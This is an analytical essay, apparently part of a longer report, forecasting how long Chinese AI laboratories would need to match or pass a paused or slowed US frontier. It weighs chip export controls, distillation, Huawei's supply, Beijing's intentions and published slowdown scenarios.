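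But 60-fold a year is probably too fast a rate to assume for a long pause. Some of the gain Scher measured came from distilling ever better models, and a pause would end the supply of better models to distil from. Some may also have come from training towards the tests in the old Artificial Analysis index, which would make a small model look more efficient than it is.

The low estimate may also be too high, at least for a laboratory with little compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the historical gain came from the switch to the Transformer, and so mainly benefited large runs. They concluded that methods for small models had improved much more slowly than people thought. A follower training at close to the frontier's scale would get most of the benefit, while one confined to small clusters might gain less than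 threefold a year.

The tenfold gap is only an example, and probably too large for the best Chinese laboratories. If China is 6.5 months behind and the leader's effective compute has been growing 13-fold a year, the remaining gap is about fourfold, because distillation has already closed the rest. On fixed hardware, the follower would close a fourfold gap in 15 months if better methods raised its effective compute threefold a year, in nine months at sixfold a year, and in six months at 16-fold a year. To close it in 6.5 months, the follower would need to match the leader's old growth rate of 13-fold a year, for example through a sixfold gain from methods and slightly more than twice the chips each year. A forecast that equates catch-up time with today's lag therefore assumes either very fast catch-up progress or a Chinese chip supply that keeps growing.

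### Where Chinese compute is heading

Until November 2026, Chinese laboratories could buy some American chips, smuggle others and rent the rest abroad. That supply then became much less certain.

Legal purchases of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips became easier in January, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, changed its rules in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS now considers exports of these chips to China case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them, according to Just Security. The Federal Register text limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive. The Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off on buying the chips, to protect the domestic chip industry. The companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics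 cards, which are meant for gaming and design and fall just under the export limits, according to 80,000 Hours.

It is hard to measure how much compute China gains from smuggling. One network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips, some with the Nvidia labels removed. A senior US official said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand. Both claims come from the US government, which wants to justify its export controls. Enforcement seems to work when governments try. After Malaysia began requiring export permits, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent.

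Renting was the largest of these routes, and usually legal. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 Nvidia servers. They carried the training data on hard drives in their suitcases because sending it over the internet could have taken months. A US rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip controls by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

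Under the new rule, an operator anywhere in the world needs a licence to provide a Chinese-owned company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a chip's speed multiplied by the precision of its arithmetic), or roughly 750 H100s. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit also covers linked data centres that share a workload, intermediaries, and chips already installed. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

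The threshold is too low to allow frontier training. At the rate assumed above, 750 H100s would need about five months to perform the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-R1. If o1, released in 2024, took ten times as many operations, which is speculative, a run of that size would take more than four years. A Chinese laboratory could still rent enough chips for small experiments, perhaps at several unconnected sites.

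The rule may be weaker than it looks. Existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and BIS will decide case by case. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover computing capacity provided as a service, and that BIS had supported a bill to give it the power to regulate such services. Someone could therefore challenge the rule in court.

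Companies have reacted anyway. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-east Asian countries, and Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, says data centres in the region now have spare capacity. Moonshot has been looking for chips in Europe, but the rule applies there too.

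### The reported delays

Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but one person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the new restrictions could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute, and its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not come out until around mid-2027.

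These accounts come from anonymous insiders, who blame the crackdown on distillation as well as the chip rule. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says the two affect releases at different times. Losing American models' outputs slows the later training stages, so it affects interim releases first, while losing rented chips affects the large pre-training runs for the next flagships. GLM-5.5 was already late when the chip rule came into force, so the rule can't explain the whole delay.

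Moonshot gained 16.7 ECI points between Kimi K2 in July 2025 and K3 a year later. It made one major release in between, so each release added about 8.4 points on average. If each release still added that much but took 12 months, Moonshot would need until about June 2027 to gain the 7.7 points that separated K3 from GPT-6 Astra. At its earlier trend of 13.8 points a year, it would get there in early February 2027. The slower releases would therefore delay parity with a frontier frozen at Astra's level by four or five months.

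That is probably close to the worst case for Moonshot. Methods keep improving while a lab waits for chips, so a model that takes twice as long to arrive should be better than if it had arrived on time. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 in late November on an existing design with 750 billion parameters, and says it performs as well as models three or four times its size. If this is true, better methods are making up for some of the missing hardware.

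The forecast for China as a whole depends on the laboratory least affected by limits on compute. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while others train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic chips. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around its Ascend processors. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether those systems can run reliably throughout a large training run.

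### What Huawei can supply

Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and that figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 without foreign memory. AI chips need a type of fast memory that China cannot make enough of. 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16 per cent of Huawei's 2026 chips used Chinese-made memory, and that the rest depended on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

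Huawei's chips are also much slower than Nvidia's. According to figures from Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin can do about 25 times as much low-precision arithmetic as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT and moves data to and from memory about five times as fast. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese hardware was improving on many measures but was still held back by major bottlenecks.

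A fall in Huawei's compute output as a share of Nvidia's would widen the gap in a continuing race, but the share is less informative if the frontier is paused. If Nvidia's output quadrupled between 2026 and 2028, a drop from 4 per cent to 1 per cent would mean Huawei was making as much compute as before. Its customers' total stock of compute would keep growing while the model they were trying to match stayed the same. For a pause, a forecaster should therefore ask how many chips Huawei will deliver and whether one laboratory can get enough of them into a single working cluster.

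A pause would not by itself send American chips to China. Amazon says it will not have enough computing power to meet its customers' demand in 2026 or 2027, so other buyers would probably take whatever the paused laboratories gave up. The US government could also tighten its chip export rules during a pause, or trade them away in negotiations with Beijing. Either decision might change the forecast more than the pause's effect on the chip market would.

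### AI that does AI research

All these growth rates assume that people do most of the research. A follower could speed up before parity if its own models took over much of that work. Suppose the follower has to close a tenfold gap on fixed hardware and its methods improve threefold a year. Once they have improved about 3.2-fold, which is halfway on a logarithmic scale, its own models double the speed of its research. The first half takes 12.6 months and the second 6.3, so parity takes 19 months instead of 25.

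But automated researchers need chips, both to run on and to test their ideas. RAND compares AI systems to remote employees, whose number depends on how much compute a country has. Epoch AI similarly argues that companies with more chips can run more of the best models on their own research, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same. In April 2026, it thought the gains from doing this were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Parrack's estimate of research speed, however, implies a smaller advantage than the ratio of chips would suggest.

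Whether that advantage matters during a slowdown depends on what the Americans have agreed to stop. Under pacing, they could keep using some of their chips and their better models for research, and could still improve faster than China. Under a complete halt to frontier research, their automated researchers would not advance the frontier, however many they could run. China's automated researchers, though fewer, would then shorten the time to parity, provided that Chinese models became useful for research before reaching parity.

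## Whether the follower would try to take the lead

All the estimates so far assume that Chinese laboratories would try to pass a paused American frontier as soon as they could. They might not, because building the best model costs more than staying close behind it, and the Chinese government may prefer to use its chips and money to deploy AI in factories and hospitals.

A forecaster can allow for this in three ways. The first is to add a delay, because the follower might wait at parity before committing to take the lead. The second is to lower the follower's speed, because it might carry on with less effort. The third is to include a probability that the follower never tries, because no number of months can describe that outcome.

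The invented follower described earlier drops to half speed at parity and gets one point ahead after eight months. A forecaster might see a 55 per cent chance of that, a 25 per cent chance that the follower first waits a year at parity, and a 20 per cent chance that it never tries. The median forecast is then eight months, but moving ten percentage points from the first possibility to the second raises it to 20 months. There is no meaningful average either way, because one outcome has no date. It is better to state the chance of overtaking by particular dates. With the original probabilities, that chance is 55 per cent within one year and 80 per cent within two. If the pause lasted only a year, the chance would stay at 55 per cent, because a follower that waited would still be at parity when the Americans resumed.

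Reduced effort matters mainly for large leads. Parrack's figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. A follower that moved half its research chips to serving customers would therefore lose about 30 per cent of its speed. If it did this when it drew level, it would need just under nine months instead of eight to get one point ahead, but 40 months instead of 30 to get 12 points ahead.

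Whether the follower wants to lead probably matters less before it reaches parity. A country that only wants to follow closely still has to keep up, although it might hurry less once the leader has paused.

### The case that China is content to follow

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. They want a general-purpose technology that makes many industries more productive. He says China is instead competing to make models efficient, get people to use them, and build them into machines. Robotics is a key target of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund, and the robot maker Unitree says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots last year.

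The main policy behind this is AI Plus, a government programme to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education, scientific research and public services. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) finds that the national plan for 2026 to 2030 repeats much of the August 2025 AI Plus document almost word for word. The previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, so official priorities have moved towards deployment. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* gives the same interpretation of the new plan.

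However, Chan attributes these priorities partly to shortages of compute and capital, so they could change if taking the lead required less compute and capital. A pause would lower those requirements, because Chinese methods would improve while the model to beat stayed the same.

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes China's strategy as a "fast follow". He writes that Chinese leaders expect to need ten years to catch up with American chip production. Until then they accept models one to two years behind, and rely on smuggled chips and stolen advances to keep the gap from growing to four or five years. They hope to win by putting their weaker models into robots, drones and weapons while the better American models are still answering questions in data centres. Alexander argues that only people who do not expect superintelligence,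 meaning AI far more capable than humans, could be so relaxed about this gap. He names DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng as an exception.

Alexander says this account comes mostly from personal conversations, so it is hard to check. It also fits poorly with the measured lag of six or seven months, which is much shorter than the one to two years such a plan would allow. Either borrowing was easier than the planners expected, or the companies are aiming higher than the plan requires.

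Beijing's handling of American chips is better evidence for the same view. The government told companies to hold off on buying Nvidia's H200, and Bessent said in November that Chinese orders were still scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government determined to have the world's best model soon would probably have let its labs buy every chip they could get.

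### The evidence of ambition

The same Five-Year Plan calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* describes this as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major Chinese national policy document, but interprets "exploring" to mean that Beijing is not yet convinced that scaling up current methods is the only route.

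The Chinese term is also ambiguous, since it can mean general-purpose AI. In the discussion under *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, one commenter points out that the phrase has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017. The reply is that the 2017 document was not a five-year plan, and that officials' promotions usually depend on the priorities in five-year plans. If that is right, even a vague clause could send some money towards general AI, though it falls well short of a target.

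Analysts have read another phrase in the plan, "extraordinary measures", in more than one way. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) connects it to a bid for global leadership in AI and other technologies. Trivium China and Chan connect it to technological self-reliance, which Chan takes to mean chips above all. The self-reliance reading fits better with the H200 decision, in which Beijing accepted somewhat slower AI progress to protect its chip industry.

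American intelligence agencies take China's ambitions more seriously. Their annual threat assessment of March 2026 concluded that China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US* reports the same judgement from an earlier assessment, so it predates the new Five-Year Plan. But a country could lead in AI either by having the best model or by using AI most widely, and Chinese leaders could pursue the second through the policies that Chan describes.

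China's AI companies are more openly ambitious than its government. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, and Zhipu's Tang Jie wants Chinese researchers to work on the "intelligence ceiling". Investors are paying for rapid progress. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* reports that Moonshot raised money in the autumn at a valuation of about $50 billion, and that DeepSeek was close to completing a $12 billion funding round.

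The two sets of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because one is mostly about the government and the other mostly about companies. For a narrow overtaking, the companies matter more, because competition among them could push China past the US even if the government never decided to take the lead. Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with one another, so once one of them matched the paused American frontier, the others would have to pass it to beat their Chinese rival.

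A commanding lead, unlike a narrow one, would take chips and money on a scale that probably requires a government decision, and there is little sign that the government has made one. A forecaster could therefore reasonably give "never tries" a low probability for a one-point lead and a much higher one for a 12-point lead.

### Chinese reactions to the slowdown proposals

Chinese officials and state media responded with suspicion to Amodei's September essay. He had called for slower progress, but had also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world (The News International, 2026, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*).

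Two days later Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper sound global governance of AI. Qi, writing in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who think both the Americans calling for a slowdown and those rejecting one want to contain China. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), also from the Global Times, adds that the same companies were still expanding their computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares.

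China Daily called the proposal a coordinated attempt to blunt China's progress, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic. It compared the American companies to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But it wanted the two countries to cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

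Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described AI in an article as a new arena of strategic rivalry between great powers. The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации* (2026), citing The Washington Post, says he accused some countries of using national security as a cover for restricting others' access to technology. A DeepSeek engineer who had worked on its V4.1 models rejected pacing because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable.

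Nobody in these reactions offered to slow down as well or said that China would use an American pause to get ahead. The proposal they were reacting to combined American restraint with tighter chip controls on China, so Chinese officials might respond differently to an American halt that outsiders could verify and that came without new restrictions. Public statements by officials and state newspapers are also weak evidence of private plans.

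### What a pause would itself change

Chinese companies can win customers without having the best model. Users have been moving to cheap models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and the less expensive version of Kimi K3, Tom's Hardware reports, and Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Giving models away has spread them widely, but Chan notes that American companies earn far more from their closed ones. A Chinese laboratory that passed the paused American frontier could charge for a model nobody else could sell, if it kept the weights private. If it published them, Chinese competitors and the paused American companies could use the model too, so the commercial reward for leading would be greatest for a laboratory willing to give up open release.

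How Chinese leaders interpreted the pause would also affect their plans. They might see it as a trap, since Ma Jihua predicts that no company will really slow down, and officials who believed him would assume that the Americans were still training in secret. Those officials would have no reason to slow down themselves and might push harder. But Chinese leaders might instead see the pause as a warning, especially if every leading American laboratory stopped at once after an accident and accepted large losses. Alexander says that China has its own debate about whether it can put safety first without losing the race, and he thinks visible American caution would help the cautious side.

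Such a change of mind has some basis. China's standards agency and its internet regulator have warned that AI may go beyond human control. At China's annual legislative meetings in March 2026, Qi Xiangdong, who chairs the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, gave a similar warning about systems with "superhuman" capabilities.

However, current Chinese rules would do little to slow a laboratory down. The Five-Year Plan provides for algorithm registration, security assessments, early warning of risks and emergency response, but the only dangers it lists are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* reported no sign in March that a comprehensive AI law was imminent. To limit training, Beijing would have to go well beyond what it has announced.

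The US-China talks of autumn 2026 have not changed this. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the preparatory talks as candid and constructive. In September, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and claimed a lead of at least a year and perhaps 18 months. That is two to three times the measured lag. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent afterwards said the two sides would share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious incidents.

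Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In its account, he did not mention the pace of development. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that this had "nothing to do with competition". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement.

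Trump said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but VOA quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation". China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule on remote access to chips that Washington announced three days before the meeting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the chip disputes were unresolved and that another meeting was expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

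A forecaster therefore has no good reason to assume that China would join an American pause. The new channel could still affect how Beijing interprets a pause, since American officials could tell their Chinese counterparts directly what had gone wrong and how to test for it. China would probably also want to help write any limits it accepted. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that in 2025 Xi proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation to set rules.

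### Signs of a switch from following to leading

Several changes would suggest that a Chinese laboratory or the government had decided to lead. Each also has a more ordinary explanation.

| Change to look for | Situation in 2026 | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory receives a large share of the best chips | Several companies compete for them | A merger, or a shortage that hurts its rivals |
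| The state funds a project to train a frontier model | State efforts concentrate on chips, robots and industrial use | A prestige project with little compute |
| The best models stay closed | Most leading laboratories publish their weights | A need for revenue, or new safety rules |
| Finished models stay internal for longer | Chinese companies tend to release quickly | More thorough testing |
| Research takes chips away from customers | Alibaba's Qwen team used most of its compute to meet commitments | Weak demand |

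Concentrating compute would be the strongest sign that the follower was trying to take the lead, because it is costly and hard to dismiss as public relations. China's chip programme, which Chan compares to the Manhattan Project, suggests what a state effort would look like. Huawei coordinates a network of chip factories, and the government supports the companies that make the factories' equipment. A similar programme for models would put one organisation in charge of several laboratories' chips and researchers.

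A move away from open release is harder to interpret. In March Premier Li Qiang promised government support for open-source AI, so if companies generally stopped releasing their models openly, that would reverse policy. A single company that stopped releasing its best model openly might only need the money. If it also withheld the model from public use while its own researchers used it, that would be much stronger evidence of an attempt to take the lead.

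The number of releases is a poor sign of whether Chinese developers are trying to take the lead. NDTV Profit reports that they released 16 models in a single month, which shows a busy industry but not a concentrated effort. A serious attempt to lead might produce fewer releases, because a laboratory would save its chips for one large training run. From outside, that would look much like the delays at Zhipu and Moonshot.

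H200 orders may be the easiest sign to follow, because sales need American licences and US officials comment on them. If Beijing told its companies to buy as many as they could, it would be accepting more competition for Huawei in return for better models sooner.

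## Scenario models of a US slowdown

Several analysts have combined estimates of the American lead, borrowing and compute to work out what would happen if the United States slowed down. The slowdowns they consider range from a complete halt to a delay in selling finished models, and some of the best-known scenarios include no slowdown. Only one of these analyses estimates how long China would take to catch up after a complete halt.

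### A complete halt

*How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted. The same group wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The halt described in the paper would force American companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. The companies might still prepare for the restart by generating training data before the halt.

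The group puts the present US lead at four to eight months but expects China to take a year to catch up, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. It gives no calculation for the one-year estimate, which implies that Chinese laboratories would lose between one-third and two-thirds of their speed. A follower that takes 12 months to cover four months of the leader's progress is moving at one-third of the leader's former speed, and one that takes 12 months to cover eight months of progress is moving at two-thirds.

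Chinese laboratories may lose less speed at the start of a halt than assumed, because they could keep learning from American models already on sale until they reached parity. If they slowed gradually, China would catch up in less than a year.

AI Futures Project treats the year as a limit on how long the US could hold back alone, and thinks an international agreement could extend that to years or even decades. The US could speed up again if Chinese dominance looked imminent, but somebody would have to notice in time, and Chinese laboratories might have an internal model that nobody outside had tested. The US would also need time to train a new frontier model. If that took three months, it would have to resume about nine months into a 12-month window to have one ready when China caught up.

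Theft could make the calculation irrelevant. The group says American companies are far from secure against a hostile state, so China might steal a model built at full speed almost as soon as it was finished. The group therefore thinks that slowing research while rushing to improve security could give the US a larger lead later.

### Slower research instead of none

Parrack, who works at the research organisation Forethought, assumes that American laboratories would cap the compute they spend on research and keep selling their models. In his view the real American advantage is a lead of several years in compute, and the lead of a few months in research matters less. On his figures, a 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes a leading American laboratory's research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one's when their models are equally good. If speed depends on compute raised to some power p, then

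1.9 = 3.5^p

p = log 1.9 / log 3.5 = 0.51

Research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so a laboratory needs about four times the chips to work twice as fast. The gain is smaller than the increase in chips because some experiments cannot begin until others have finished, and a bigger team will sometimes try the same idea twice.

This means that a cap on research compute would slow research fairly little. An American laboratory that gave up half its research compute would keep 71 per cent of its speed. It could match the Chinese laboratory's research speed with 29 per cent of its own compute. Parrack suggests that the Americans could instead use, for example, twice as much compute for research as China does, which would make them about 1.4 times as fast and let their lead grow.

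If American research is 1.9 times as fast, the lead should already be growing quickly, but until the autumn of 2026 it was not, probably because Chinese laboratories were borrowing from American work. On Parrack's figures, a Chinese laboratory's own research would give it 53 per cent of the American speed, so borrowing would have to supply the other 47 per cent for it to keep up. If all borrowing ended when the US halted, a follower 6.5 months behind would need 12.3 months to catch up. This is close to AI Futures Project's estimate of one year, but the agreement is weak support for either figure, because both start from similar estimates of the lead and neither rests on a measurement of Chinese speed without American help.

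The next table uses the same reasoning to give rough estimates of how long the lead would last under caps of different sizes. It starts from a lead of 6.5 months and treats research speed as the speed at which capability improves, though Parrack doesn't claim they are the same. In the third column, China keeps its present speed whatever the Americans do. In the last column, the borrowed 47 per cent slows down along with the American frontier.

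| Research compute the Americans keep | American speed | Months until the lead is gone, China at full speed | Months until the lead is gone, borrowing slows too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 71% | 22 | 42 |
| A quarter | 50% | 13 | 25 |
| A tenth | 32% | 9.5 | 18 |
| None | 0% | 6.5 | 12 |

ChinaTalk considers similar limits on inputs, such as caps on compute or on the use of AI to automate research, and concludes that the US would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. The table suggests that after two years at half the research compute, the US would have lost seven months, and so its whole lead, if China kept its full speed, but 3.7 months if Chinese borrowing slowed too. ChinaTalk's conclusion therefore holds for a short cap in either case, but for a cap that lasts for years it depends on China slowing down as well.

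AI Futures Project proposes a severe cap that would apply once AI can do all of a company's software engineering. Companies would have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research, and publish the results of that research. That leaves at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. The group assumes that safety research would indirectly contribute as much progress as another 5 per cent of compute. Counting that contribution, a company that now spends half its compute on research and training would be left with about a fifth of its present amount, which falls between the second and third rows of the table. However, the square-root rule may no longer hold once AI does most of the work.

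Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains why. If automation makes research effort grow extremely quickly, how well that effort can run in parallel may matter much more than it has in the past. With p at 0.3 instead of 0.51, a 3.5-fold advantage in compute would make American research only 1.5 times as fast. But a lower p also means a cap slows research less, since giving up half the compute would then reduce its speed by 19 per cent instead of 29. A mistake about p therefore changes Parrack's estimate of the American advantage more than it changes his conclusion that the loss from pacing is acceptable.

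Limiting the growth of compute could delay AI progress much more than a single cut would. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models slower but continued growth in compute. Under OpenAI's compute projections, AI would reach an 80 per cent success rate on month-long tasks about seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. American laboratories that stopped adding research chips for several years might therefore fall much further below their old trend than the table implies. The same would apply to Chinese laboratories that could not get more chips.

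Delays may also slow a laboratory that works at full speed. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and that a steadier pace might have avoided such setbacks. An uncapped laboratory that lost two months in every 12 would average 83 per cent of its full speed. One that was capped at half its research compute but never had to stop would average 71 per cent, so the cap would slow it much less than the table suggests.

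### Using older models for research

As an alternative to the compute cap, AI Futures Project suggests that the government let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. It projects that this rule would slow progress less than the cap while models are weak and more once they are strong. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development might accept the rule, because if they are right, it would slow progress very little.

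The group sees a benefit in releasing new models to the public before a company's own researchers can use them, but in a race with China this is also the rule's main weakness. The rule would slow American companies' research, while a Chinese laboratory with access to the latest American model, perhaps through a reseller, could use it for research up to nine months before the company that built it. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period has the same flaw on a much smaller scale.

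### When the compute advantage might not be enough

Parrack considers three objections to relying on compute: China might pool its chips when the US cannot, export controls might fail during the slowdown, and the US might accidentally lose its lead.

*Why America Wins*, AI Futures Project's analysis of *AI 2027*, gives figures that help with the objection about pooling. China has 15 per cent of the world's advanced chips in that analysis and puts 10 per cent of the world's total into one national project, while the largest American project has 15 to 20 per cent. The American advantage is only 1.5- to 2-fold, so by the square-root rule American research would be 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast, not 1.9. The Americans would have to keep between half and two-thirds of their research compute to match the Chinese project's research speed, which would leave them much less room to slow down.

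The US could respond by pooling its own chips. If it put two-thirds of its 75 per cent share into one project, as China does in the scenario, that project would have five times the Chinese project's compute. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the US government intervenes in the supply of compute using the Defense Production Act, which gives it powers over private industry. Such a step would need political support that no slowdown had in 2026. China had not pooled its chips either, although *AI 2027* has it start that year.

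The objection about export controls is more serious, because a slowdown and a looser chip policy would reinforce each other. If an American laboratory halved its research compute and its Chinese rival doubled its own, the American laboratory's 3.5-fold advantage in compute would become a slight disadvantage, and the Chinese laboratory would do research about 7 per cent faster than the American one. Either change alone would leave the Americans ahead in research speed. Without a slowdown, AI Futures Project expects a slight American lead in 2027 that shrinks to almost nothing by 2030 if the controls stay weak, and a strong lead lasting to 2035 and beyond if the US enforces them well.

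*Why America Wins* also argues that China could not make up for its lack of chips with talent. It estimates that a thousandfold increase in researchers, all as good as the best humans, would speed up progress only 25 times if compute stayed the same, and concludes that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times would make little difference. But the estimate doesn't support that conclusion, because if each doubling of talent sped up research by the same proportion, four times the talent would make research 1.9 times as fast. That is enough to cancel the whole advantage that Parrack gives the Americans. The paper's better argument is its doubt that China has such a talent advantage at all, since the US attracts researchers from the whole world.

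The last objection, that the US might lose its lead by accident, is also the main argument of people who oppose any slowdown. It depends on whether the US could win the lead back.

### Holding finished models back

ChinaTalk argues that a six-month delay in releasing US models might hardly change the US lead over China, though many people would expect it to shorten the lead by six months. It assumes that China gains about six months of progress from distillation and other ways of following the US. If American laboratories held their models back for six months longer, Chinese laboratories would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from.

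Whether this is right depends on whether one compares China with the released American models or the internal ones. Suppose American laboratories normally hold a finished model for two months before releasing it, and the best Chinese model is 6.5 months behind the best released American one, and so 8.5 months behind the best internal one. The American laboratories then lengthen the hold to eight months but keep developing at full speed. The next table shows China's position after it has adjusted, depending on how much of the extra delay passes through to its own progress.

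| Delay passed on to China | Months behind the best released US model | Months behind the best internal US model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Three months | 3.5 | 11.5 |
| All six months | 6.5 | 14.5 |

The internal lead doesn't shrink in any of these cases. If Chinese laboratories learn nothing from American models, the delay eliminates almost all of the public lead and leaves the internal lead unchanged. If they depend completely on those models, the public lead stays the same and the internal lead grows by six months. mtslive similarly argues that Chinese laboratories that rely on frontier models would not necessarily take over if public American models improved more slowly.

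Published measurements of the lag would be misleading during such a delay, because they compare released models. In the first two rows, China would seem to be catching up although the real gap had stayed the same or grown. If the Americans held their models for nine months and the Chinese did not depend on them, the best public model in the world would be Chinese, although its developer would still be 8.5 months behind.

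The table's weak point is its assumption that American laboratories keep developing as fast as before, since they pay for chips partly by selling their newest models. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* reports that the American share of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, has fallen from around 70 per cent to around 30 per cent in a year. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for GPT-5.5. American companies still dominate the expensive end of the market, but they would find it harder to charge so much for models that were eight months old. If they bought fewer chips as a result, the internal lead could shrink.

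A longer release delay also gives thieves more time to steal a model before its developer has earned anything from it. Delaying release therefore protects the lead only if the laboratories can keep their unreleased models secure.

ChinaTalk suggests combining release delays with limits on inputs. The limits would slow the American frontier, and the delays would give China less to borrow in the meantime. The result would be closer to the last column of the earlier table on research caps, in which the lead lasts almost twice as long.

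### Building a larger lead first

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures, neither of which includes an American slowdown. In one, the US closes the loopholes in its chip controls and disrupts distillation. By 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China does not match that year's biggest advances until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the US leaves the loopholes open or loosens its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

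Anthropic does not show how these policies would produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, but it cites an estimate that the US would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it strengthened the controls. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, as IFP's figures imply, an 11-fold advantage is worth about 11 months. Compute alone would therefore bring the lead almost to the bottom of Anthropic's range. To reach 24 months, the advantage would have to compound, as Anthropic expects, for example because better models and more chips sped up American research. Anthropic also says in its introduction that China might overtake the US in the second future, but its full description has China still slightly behind, so it never explains how China would overtake.

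The two futures are best used as starting points for forecasting a pause. A US that stopped with a lead of 12 to 24 months could wait much longer before being overtaken than one that stopped with a lead of six months. Since Anthropic published the two futures in May, American laboratories have made distillation harder, which is one of the policies in the first future.

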